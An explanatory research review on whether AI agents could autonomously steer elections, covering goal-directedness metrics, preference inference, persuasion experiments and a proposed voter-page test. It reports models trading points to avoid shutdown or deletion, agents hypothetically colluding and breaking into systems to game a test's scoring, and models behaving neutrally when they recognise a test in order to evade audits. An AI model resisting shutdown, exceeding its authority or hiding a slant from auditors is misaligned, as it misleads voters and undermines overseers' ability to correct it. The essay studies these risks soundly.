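Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres, and the model would reach 17 using its full ability. (These heights are invented.) If it reaches 16.5, it has gained 1.5 of the 2 centimetres available above chance, so it scores 0.75. A model with little skill can still score 1 by doing its best, so the measure separates effort from ability.

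The test needs an estimate of a model's full ability, which the researchers obtained by breaking each task into parts. They asked models to measure a block, think of possible arrangements, and carry out a building plan separately. They then simulated how well a model would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had separately.

Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full effort on at least some tasks. The measuring tool gave slightly wrong readings, so a careful model would measure each block several times. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro noted that it should probably measure each block more than once, but it measured each only once and built a poor tower. In another test, the tower fell partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. Models that scored higher on effort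 mostly built higher towers in that test too, though the Gemini models did not fit the pattern.

Everitt and colleagues point out that their score covers only the goal in the prompt, not any goals the model acquired in training. A model that has learned to keep its answers short, for example, may measure too few blocks. A political goal could also lower the score, but so could many other things. A low score would suggest a political cause only if the score changed depending on which party stood to gain.

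### Inferring a goal from decisions

Another method works out which goal would best explain a model's decisions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to medical diagnosis, using four conditions (structural heart disease, diabetes, fever and infant colic) and four model settings (GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout).

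For each patient, they asked the model how probable the condition was. In a separate conversation, they asked for a decision, which could be yes, no or a deferral. If the model thinks the probability is p, the expected costs are

Yes: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

No: p × cost of a missed illness

Defer: cost of deferring

Suppose the probability of illness, p, is 0.2, and the penalties are 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. The expected penalty is 0.8 for saying yes and 1.0 for saying no, so deferring is best. If the penalty for a missed illness is only 2, the expected penalty for saying no falls to 0.4, and saying no is best. The researchers found the penalties that made each model's decisions most likely, allowing for some randomness. Only the ratios between the penalties matter, because doubling all three would leave every choice the same.

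The researchers also asked the models for the costs directly, once in general terms and once for a specific patient. The table shows how often the model's decision was the best one under each set of costs. For the last column, they put the model's earlier probability into the decision prompt and fitted the costs again.

| Model | Stated costs, general | Stated costs, specific patient | Inferred costs | Inferred costs, probability in prompt |
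|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models' statements were poor guides to their decisions. Their stated views often exaggerated how much worse it was to miss an illness than to raise a false alarm. If this holds for politics, asking an agent which result it is pursuing would be an unreliable way to find out.

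The comparison favours the inferred costs, though, because the researchers fitted those costs, but not the stated ones, to the same decisions used to test them. They also asked the models what the costs "should be", and a model could answer that sincerely while deciding by another standard. High consistency can be trivial too. In some settings the models nearly always deferred, and a model that always gives the same answer fits some set of costs perfectly.

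The last column gives a more serious reason to doubt that the models have fixed goals. The prompt repeated a probability the model had already given, so it should have added no new information. Yet the models became more decisive, and the severity they assigned to each mistake, as inferred from their choices, changed substantially. If an agent has a settled view of how bad each mistake is, hearing its own probability estimate again should not change that view.

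Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The inferred costs usually moved in the right direction, but moved the wrong way in 12.5 per cent of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25 per cent with minimal reasoning. An instruction to treat two candidates equally might therefore fail simply because the model applies it badly.

In a political version, an agent could check claims about two candidates. It would estimate the probability that each claim was false, then delete it, keep it or refer it to a person. If it needed to be much more certain before deleting a claim about one candidate than about the other, its decisions would imply that it weighed errors about the two candidates differently, which it might not report. The researcher would still have to find out whether the agent was trying to affect the election.

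### Giving up points to avoid an outcome

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested whether models would sacrifice an assigned goal. Each model was told to get as many points as possible in a game where it picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also had an unwelcome consequence for the model: less computing power, loss of recent capabilities, human oversight, a shutdown, or possible deletion. In a sixth version, picking 2 earned it free time. The researchers varied the strength of the consequence from 0 to 10 and asked each question 50 times at every level.

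Eight models and six versions made 48 combinations. In 23 of them, the model's choices had a statistically significant relationship to the strength of the consequence. The researchers classed only five of the 48 as showing a coherent trade-off, 17 as showing a weak one, and 26 as showing none.

Claude Opus 4.1 took the three points only when the chance of deletion was zero. It ignored most of the other threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up the points only once the chance of deletion reached about 50 per cent. In the only case that the researchers classed as a gradual trade-off, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked 3 less often as the loss of capabilities became more severe.

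The count of five is probably too low. A model qualified only if its choices changed in one direction at every step from 0 to 10, so a small random reversal between two levels was enough to disqualify it. How often GPT-4o took the points varied by 90 percentage points with the severity of the capability loss, but the researchers classed this as weak because the change was uneven. A model that always takes the three points may just be following its instructions. The models also had no reason to expect real consequences, since the researchers could not have carried out most of these threats.

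A model might avoid shutdown only to score more points later. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues added a sentence stating that this was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices barely changed, which suggests that it was not protecting future points. GPT-4o became more averse to oversight, although oversight should matter less when the game is ending.

The researchers think GPT-5 may have been protecting future points in one version, because its response to capability loss was no longer statistically significant. But the estimated effect fell only from −0.20 to −0.16, and they asked each question 10 times in this experiment instead of 50. The smaller sample could explain the loss of significance.

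A researcher could easily adapt the game to politics by making a choice of 3 also send a donation to a political party, then varying the party and the amount. A model that gave up points to prevent donations to one party, and gave up more points as the amount grew, would be sacrificing task performance for a political result.

Such a preference should also carry over to cases the researcher has not yet tried. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests this by changing the details of an outcome. A model might prefer a carbon tax to a wind subsidy, and a carbon tax with a rebate to one without, yet prefer the subsidy to the tax with the rebate. The paper reports that current models are less coherent than earlier work suggested, and that whether a model reasons before answering affects its coherence more than its size does. An agent with inconsistent rankings like these would have trouble pursuing one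 outcome as the details of a campaign changed.

### A test with a voter information page

A researcher could combine these ideas by asking an agent to update a voter information page for a simulated town. The page explains how to vote and describes two invented candidates for mayor. The researcher measures the model's ranking of policies in separate conversations, then gives one candidate policies from near the top and the other policies from near the bottom. The researcher instructs the agent to treat both candidates equally, and swaps their names and order between runs.

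The researcher first varies whether the page can affect the vote, telling some agents that it will go online a week before the election and others that it won't be published. An agent might take less care over an unpublished page, so the researcher tells a third group that the page will go online as a public record after the polls close. That page has much the same readers and need for accuracy as one published before the election, but it can't change the result.

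The second change varies which candidate benefits from the text. The town has moved a polling station, and the page must include a notice of the move, which is the same in every run. In half the runs, a background file describes people in that district as mostly supporting the candidate the model prefers, and in the other half as mostly supporting the opponent. An agent that has only learned to write warmly about certain policies has no reason to make the notice harder to find when it helps the opponent.

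Finally, an editor reverses the agent's first slanted edit and asks it to finish the page. In some other runs, the editor reverses a neutral edit, because an agent may redo any work that is reversed. The researcher checks whether the agent stops praising its preferred candidate and starts helping that candidate in a different part of the page.

| Explanation | Page cannot affect the vote | Notice helps the opponent | Editor reverses the slant |
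|---|---|---|---|
| Output slant | The slant stays about the same. | The notice stays equally clear. | The agent accepts the change or repeats similar wording. |
| Political goal | The slant shrinks or disappears. | The notice becomes less clear. | The agent helps the same candidate in another way. |
| Obedience to an operator | The slant may shrink. | The notice helps whomever the operator seems to favour. | The agent tries again if it thinks the operator wants this. |
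| Provider restriction | The same subjects remain missing. | The notice changes only if it touches a restricted subject. | The same gap returns. |
| Role-play | The result depends on the character. | The result depends on the character. | The character may persist for the rest of the session. |

People who don't know the purpose of each run would judge which candidate the page favours. If it favours the model's preferred candidate in 65 per cent of runs before the election and 64 per cent after the polls close, that is output slant, which could still mislead voters. If the share falls from 65 to 50 per cent after the polls close, the agent's behaviour depends on whether the page can affect the vote. A goal becomes the better explanation if the results from the polling notice and the reversed edits agree in new sessions.

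Detecting a fall from 65 to 50 per cent would take about 170 runs in each group, by the formula used for the effort experiments, and detecting a fall from 55 to 50 per cent would take nearly 1,600. A small pilot could therefore miss a weak goal.

The agent might also behave neutrally because it recognises the test. In some experiments, models have acted strategically on values they acquired in training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems become more capable, because a system with other aims may find it useful to behave well. A neutral page is therefore more reassuring about how the agent behaves under test conditions than about how it would behave in elections where it has more to gain and less chance of being caught.

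### Other reasons an agent might seem political

An agent that is obeying its operator can show every sign of pursuing a political outcome. Suppose the town's files include a newsletter from the ruling party, and the agent concludes that its operator wants the sitting mayor to win, despite the instruction to be neutral. It might then slant the page, try again if someone undoes the change, and stop once the polls close. To test this, the researcher can remove such hints or make the operator appear to favour the other candidate. If the slant changes sides, the agent is following what it believes the operator wants.

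A model provider's restrictions can also look like an agent's political choice. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in agents that had email accounts and control of their own virtual computers. One agent, Quinn, ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A researcher asked Quinn about a Hong Kong court's decision to jail the newspaper owner Jimmy Lai for 20 years. Quinn's private notes listed the charges and the international condemnation, then stopped mid-phrase with the message "An unknown error occurred".

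The same error appeared when Quinn tried to summarise research on censorship in DeepSeek-R1. Its answer described part of the research, switched to a Chinese sentence meaning it could not answer for now, and stopped. Shapira and colleagues attribute the interruptions to the provider's service. Quinn had already found the information and was preparing to report it, so the missing text is poor evidence that the agent wanted to hide anything.

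On a voter page, such an interruption could leave out material that helps one candidate. Anyone can download Kimi K2.5, so a researcher could run it on another computer to see whether the errors disappear. If they did, the restriction would be in the company's service; otherwise, training would be a more likely cause. In either case, a restriction that cuts off a subject gives the agent no reason to help the same side in some other way.

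Role-play is harder to rule out, because a character can pursue an outcome throughout a session. The researcher should avoid any hint of a secret mission, present the job as an ordinary work request and repeat it with several backgrounds. If the model favours a different candidate in each, the political aim probably belongs to the character. Favouring the same candidate every time would be stronger evidence of a goal, but that goal could belong to the assistant persona or to something else in the network.

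### How much evidence is enough

In the 1970s, several teams tried to teach language to apes. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare that work with research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They say the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory. They urge researchers who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

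A transcript in which an agent restores a slanted sentence would be an anecdote of this kind. It would be stronger evidence if the researcher also reported how many agents did so, how many restored neutral sentences, and how many stopped when the page could no longer affect the vote. The researcher should also decide before the test which results would count against a political goal. Otherwise, almost any result could seem to support one, because the researcher could take a slanted page as the agent acting on its goal and a neutral page as the agent hiding it.

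Shapira and colleagues defend their method by arguing that a single concrete example can prove that a weakness exists. Quinn's errors prove that an agent can fail to deliver political information it has already found. They don't establish how often this happens or why, and the case study includes no comparison with a similar number of neutral questions. A claim about an agent's goal needs that comparison because it is a claim about why the agent acted.

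### Persistence without a political opinion

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* seldom started projects of their own. Their software woke them every 30 minutes and let them schedule future work, so they could have pursued a goal over many days. Instead, they usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. Faults in the scheduling software may partly explain this, but the researchers saw no self-directed projects after repairing it.

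A task was enough to keep some agents going. When a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, they continued for at least nine days. They started with a question about how agents might coordinate, then designed a system for it.

Agents working on a task could go much further without any political aim. Suppose a developer gives a large group of agents a computer security test and tries to keep them apart. The agents find a way to exchange messages, and together they break into another company's systems to learn how the test is scored.

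Such agents would be working together persistently toward a goal, well beyond what anyone had authorised, but the goal would come from the test, and none of them would need a political opinion. An agent that keeps trying to change a voter page could likewise be pursuing a high score from whatever system grades its work. A researcher could check this by reversing the grading so that it rewards help for the candidate the model ranks low. If the agent then starts helping that candidate instead, it was pursuing the score.

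## What autonomous electoral steering would require

Autonomous electoral steering occurs when an AI system acts to change who wins an election because of its own preference, without a person directing it to. A voter information page that favours one candidate could be an example, but the model that wrote it might instead have learned slanted wording or followed a campaign's instructions. Readers could see the same page in all three cases.

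### Three ways a model could affect an election

A model's slanted answers could influence voters even if the model has no political goal and doesn't know that an election is taking place. For example, if millions of people ask a chatbot about a carbon tax and its answers are a little too favourable, some of them may think better of the party that proposes the tax.

People can also direct models to steer elections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. It also warns that even if every campaign had access to the best systems, a company supplying the models could tilt a contest by deciding which positions they will argue for. In these cases the preference about the election belongs to people, and the model only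 has to follow instructions or its training.

Some cases can fall between direction and autonomy. A developer could secretly train a model to pursue one party's victory and then let it work unsupervised. This is closer to direction because a person chose the aim, but a researcher watching the model might not be able to distinguish it from a model that had acquired the same aim by accident.

Evidence that models can change voters' minds bears directly on the effects of politically slanted answers and of people using models to influence elections. It makes autonomous steering plausible only if the model also meets several other conditions.

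### A preference about who wins

A model can steer an election on its own account only if it wants something that one result would serve better than another. It need not be loyal to a party. A model that wanted only a carbon tax could work for the candidate who promised one, and a model that wanted less human oversight could work for the candidate who promised less regulation. Neither would need any other political opinion.

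In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 18 assistants vote 100 times each in a simulated contest between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. They designed the prompt to prevent refusals and reversed the order of the names in half the runs. Sixteen models chose Biden every time. Gemini Pro 1.0 chose him 74 times and Alpaca, a small model from Stanford, 84 times. These answers are very stable, but they are forced choices with no consequences, from models that developers have since replaced.

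A model's views on issues do not always determine which candidate it would favour. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, put 46 questions from a large American election survey to 31 models. Some models looked moderate overall because their strong liberal and conservative views cancelled out. Mistral Nemo, for instance, was strongly liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on gun control and policing. If such a model had to choose between a typical Democrat and a typical Republican, its choice would depend on which issues it weighed most heavily.

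To measure this, they scored each conservative answer +1 and each liberal answer −1 and calculated the variance, which for such scores is

V = 1 − m²

where m is the average answer. V is 0 for someone who always takes the same side and 1 for someone who splits evenly. People who called themselves strong partisans averaged 0.6, and a respondent with that score gives about 82 per cent of their answers on one side. The most common score among the models was similar, and larger models tended to be more consistent. On a second measure, however, most of the models that Aldahoul and colleagues charted were less consistent than the median voter. Whether a typical model resembles a partisan or a voter with mixed views therefore depends partly on the statistic.

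### Whether the pushes add up

A developer can run many copies of one model at once and releases new versions every few months. Users talk to them in different languages and with different system prompts. If the models push voters towards one candidate in some of these contexts and towards the opponent in others, much of the effect cancels out.

Let N be the number of voters reached, e the share whose vote changes in whichever direction the model pushes, and p the share of contexts that push towards candidate A. The model moves N × e × p votes towards A and N × e × (1 − p) towards the opponent, so the net result is

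Votes moved = N × e × (2p − 1)

Suppose a model reaches ten million voters and changes the votes of one in a hundred. These numbers are invented to show the effect of p.

| Share of contexts pushing towards A (p) | Net votes moved towards A |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100,000 |
| 0.9 | 80,000 |
| 0.75 | 50,000 |
| 0.6 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

At p = 0.6, four-fifths of the potential effect disappears. Rival models can also reduce the effect. If 70 per cent of these voters used a model with p at 0.9 and the rest used one with p at 0.2, the combined p would be 0.69, and the net effect would be 38,000 votes.

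A model therefore needs to push in a consistent direction to have a large effect across a whole country, but a single agent could matter in a town where 50 votes separate the candidates. The evidence on consistency is mixed. When Potter and colleagues forced models to vote, p was at or near 1. But when Aldahoul and colleagues asked different versions of Llama to rule on Supreme Court cases, the versions took different sides, and the smallest sided more often with the conservative justices. Language can also matter, as Mistral's answers to the Swiss ballots showed.

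The formula also applies to a system that has a slant but no goal, so a high p is not evidence of a goal. It also leaves out several things that could matter more than p, especially which voters the system addresses. A chatbot with a slant influences whoever asks it questions, but an agent that wanted a candidate to win would do better to look for undecided voters in close districts. If it reached 200,000 of them and changed 3 per cent of their votes (these figures are also invented), it would move 6,000 votes, which is few nationally but enough to decide a seat with a margin of 5,000.

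Choosing an audience is different from tailoring a message to someone who is already listening, and experiments have found little benefit from tailoring. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), reports an average gain of 0.43 percentage points from using personal information. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports no evidence that customised messages did better than a single generic one. Neither result measures how much a model could gain by choosing whom to contact.

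The formula also assumes that pushes in both directions are equally strong. If e were 1.3 per cent towards candidate A and 0.7 per cent towards the opponent, a model with p at 0.5 would still move 30,000 votes towards A. The formula counts votes rather than the margin between the candidates. Someone who switches candidates changes the margin by two, while someone who votes instead of staying at home changes it by one.

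### Influence without an instruction to persuade

Several experiments have measured how people's views change when they talk to a model that nobody has told to persuade them. Potter and colleagues had 695 American registered voters exchange five messages with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo about Biden's and Trump's policies. Before and after the exchange, participants divided 100 per cent between the two candidates to show their leaning. All three models presented views favourable to Biden, whatever the participant's own politics. Nearly 20 per cent of the initial Trump supporters came to support Trump less, and 24 per cent of the neutral participants moved towards Biden. Biden's simulated lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points.

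This experiment comes closest to showing an unprompted effect on voting. But it recorded what people said just after the conversation, and Potter and colleagues could not identify which feature of the conversation had changed their minds. Among neutral voters, the shift was larger when the model's replies leaned more towards Biden, which suggests that the slant contributed.

Aldahoul and colleagues studied policy questions instead of candidates. They asked 1,500 Americans whether they supported four proposals each, and randomly decided for each question whether the participant would talk to a chatbot. The chatbot used a model that had shown extreme views on that topic, but the researchers did not ask it to argue for them. Participants had to spend at least three minutes with it. Two-thirds of their messages asked for information, and only 3.5 per cent asked for the model's own position.

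People who had used the chatbot were about 5 percentage points more likely to give the same answer as the model. The effect was 7 points on immigration and 8 on policing, and it was no smaller among people who followed politics closely. The model was known to be extreme on the topics tested, so the average effect on everyday political questions may be smaller. The effects on votes could also partly cancel out, because a model such as Mistral Nemo would move people left on immigration and right on policing.

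The 5 points are also hard to interpret because participants with a chatbot typically spent almost four minutes on a question, while those without one spent about 16 seconds. Some chatbot users may have changed their answers because they learned about the subject, and a balanced article might have moved them the same way.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) offers some support for that explanation. It compares conversations with six models to deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss policy in small groups. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans talked to a model about one of 12 topics or, as a control, about travel. Across 65 proposals, the conversations on those topics tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, while the travel conversations showed no such pattern.

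So a change of view after talking to a model doesn't always result from slant. Agreement with the polls doesn't rule out slant either, because the association was only a tendency and the conversations didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together the way the polls had. Hewitt and colleagues also found no significant overall difference between the six models' effects on opinion, although five of the companies that made them compete with one another and the sixth, DeepSeek, is Chinese. Models from different developers could apparently push voters in similar directions without coordination.

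Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots' answers to simple questions about historical events influenced readers' social and political opinions. According to Dolan (2026), this could happen even when the information was accurate. A model can select and frame facts to one side's advantage without intending to.

### Persuasion on instruction

Two large studies published in December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, tested models that researchers had told to persuade. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reviews both. In the *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election to rate their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100. Each participant then had a three-round conversation with a model that argued for one of the candidates. Support for that candidate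 rose by about 2 to 3 points on average, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later.

The models had more effect on people who had opposed their candidate. In conversations about policy, the model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, according to Science in Poland. The team ran similar experiments with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift was in opinions about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Opinions about an unfamiliar proposal are probably easier to change than opinions about Trump.

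These shifts are bigger than those from political advertising, which Vargiu and Nai estimate changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. But Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. They had also agreed to take part, whereas people outside an experiment can end the chat.

For the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model raised its persuasive effect by about 1.6 points. Methods for making a given model more persuasive could raise it by more. In one, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most, and the system sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 to 9 points, matching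 a much larger version of GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore build a capable persuader from a model that anyone can download. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

In 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared how well models and skilled people could persuade others. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policies, held a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether their partner was human. The table gives the effects in percentage points, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

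| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 16 hours of paid research, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

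The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. A model might therefore be no better than a good human campaigner where only short messages are allowed.

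### From a changed attitude to a changed vote

An average shift of 3 points on a 100-point scale can occur with or without any votes changing. If every participant's support for Trump moves from 70 to 67, the average falls by 3 points and nobody's vote changes. If three people in a hundred move from 100 to 0 while the others stay put, the average also falls by 3 points, but three votes change. The e in the formula is the share of changed votes, so using an average attitude shift in its place would be wrong.

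How much a method changes people's attitudes can also be a poor guide to whether it will make them act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked people to sign real petitions. Participants were more likely to sign than people who chatted about a neutral subject, by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 points in the second. But the models and strategies that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type.

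The effect on signing was mostly among people who already supported the cause, while attitudes changed mainly among those who didn't. In an election, a model might gain more by getting a candidate's supporters to vote than by converting opponents. But signing a petition online takes only a minute or two. So did donating to charity in the comparison with canvassers, where participants chose how much of a £1 bonus to give away. The published effects are on stated preferences, signatures and small donations, so the effect on votes is still an estimate.

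To steer an election, an agent needs some means of changing votes. Persuasion is the means researchers have measured best, but an agent could instead affect the result by making a polling notice hard to find or sending out the wrong date.

An AI system would also need access to voters. Popular chatbots already have some, since hundreds of millions of people use them every week and some ask about politics, but a chatbot cannot choose who asks. An agent with an email account can choose whom to write to, but strangers may ignore it, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that platforms increasingly verify who is sending messages. They add that a 14-minute political conversation is hard to reproduce unless participants are paid.

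### Acting without instruction

Electoral steering is autonomous only if nobody told the model to do it. In practice this is a matter of degree, because an assistant always works under some instructions. If a user asks for a neutral briefing and the model deliberately leaves out one candidate's best argument, the steering is autonomous even though a person started the task.

The studies of unprompted influence do not show this kind of action. Researchers chose the subject, participants asked the questions, and the models answered. The effort experiments by Slama et al. and by Zhou and Ackerman come closer, but found little sign that models work harder for causes they rank highly. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents that were free to start projects seldom started any. Agents that far exceed their authority to score well on a test show more initiative, but they use it for an assigned task.

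None of these experiments gave a model both a ranking of candidates and a realistic opportunity to help one of them without being asked. An experiment like the one with the voter information page would provide both.

### Planning beyond one conversation

A model could influence an election without a long-term plan. Its copies share the same network, so if that network favoured a candidate, every copy could push for that candidate in its own conversation without remembering or contacting the others. To an outside observer, this would resemble output slant.

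A plan would matter more because persuasion fades. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after 5 to 10 months, the effect of the AI conversations on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect, originally 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. A conversation a year before an election would achieve little unless the model followed it up. A model that knew the date could push harder in the final week without a plan.

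An AI system would need an aim that lasts from one session to the next to contact the same voter repeatedly, find out who is undecided, or prepare an account that people trust by election day. The two agents in *Agents of Chaos* that exchanged messages for nine days kept going because someone had asked them to. The persuasion experiments help less here because they mostly tested the effect of one conversation about an issue. In the comparison with debaters, Hackenburg and his co-authors recommend testing whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase that effect.

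### Whether anyone would stop it

Steering could succeed even if people noticed it, but only if nobody corrected it before the votes were counted. A developer might not correct it because they dismissed the evidence or agreed with the slant.

Voters are unlikely to make that correction themselves. In the comparison with debaters, whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false (r = 0.05). Suspicion of bias does seem to help. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants in the treatment groups rated the model less persuasive and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

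Researchers and developers can detect a lean more easily than voters can, because they can put the same questions to a model many times. Favouring one candidate consistently would make a model more effective at steering voters, but also easier to detect. By the usual formula for sample size, an auditor would need about 200 independent prompts to distinguish a model that favours candidate A in 60 per cent of contexts from one that favours neither, and about a dozen if the model favours A in 90 per cent. A developer could then try to reduce the lean, as Potter and colleagues did with some success by adjusting a model's internal activity.

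An audit of this kind would miss a model that behaved neutrally whenever it recognised a test, or that tried to influence only a few thousand voters in close districts. A model with a strong and consistent preference would probably need to be able to do one of these things to escape correction for long.

### Whether capability will bring a shared aim

Some researchers expect the missing conditions to be met as models improve. Mazeika and colleagues found more coherent rankings in more capable models, and they suggest that models are acquiring goals of their own. Developers also want agents that can finish long jobs without supervision, and the persistence this requires could also help an agent pursue aims of its own. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention that AI systems with misaligned objectives could use persuasion on the people who audit them.

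On this view, treating the conditions as independent is misleading. A more capable model might plan better, persuade better and recognise tests more often, so the conditions could come to hold together. Multiplying their separate probabilities would then give far too low a figure. For example, someone who gave each of six conditions a 30 per cent chance would conclude that the chance of all six was below one in a thousand.

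Others expect assistant training to prevent a shared political aim. Slama and her co-authors suggest that rewarding models for doing what users ask may keep the models' preferences from affecting their work. In the Swedish writing tests, models nearly always argued for the side the user had chosen. If the simulator view is right, copies of a model may also lack a common aim because one could be playing a conservative speechwriter and another a socialist campaigner, even though both run on the same network.

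Potter and colleagues also tested base models, and the results complicate the argument from training. Mixtral's base version voted for Biden 47 times out of 100, and its assistant version voted for him all 100 times. Llama 3's base version chose him 85 times and its assistant version 100. Training made the models' choices more uniform rather than more fragmented. Some of the change may only reflect better question-answering, since all 15 of the Llama base model's votes for Trump came when his name was listed first. Still, assistant training evidently does not guarantee neutrality between candidates.

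Fragmented personas are stronger evidence against copies of an AI system sharing a plan than against their sharing a political leaning. If each copy leans slightly towards the same candidate, their effects can add up without a common purpose. To work together for that candidate, the copies would have to keep the same aim while playing different characters and serving different clients, including the opponent's campaign.

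If coherent rankings turn into aims as capability grows, more capable models should do increasingly better work for the parties they rank highly than for other parties, even when instructed to treat all parties equally. If assistant training prevents rankings from becoming aims, that difference should stay near zero however coherent the rankings become. Zhou and Ackerman could not afford to test the most capable models, so their results don't show which prediction is right.
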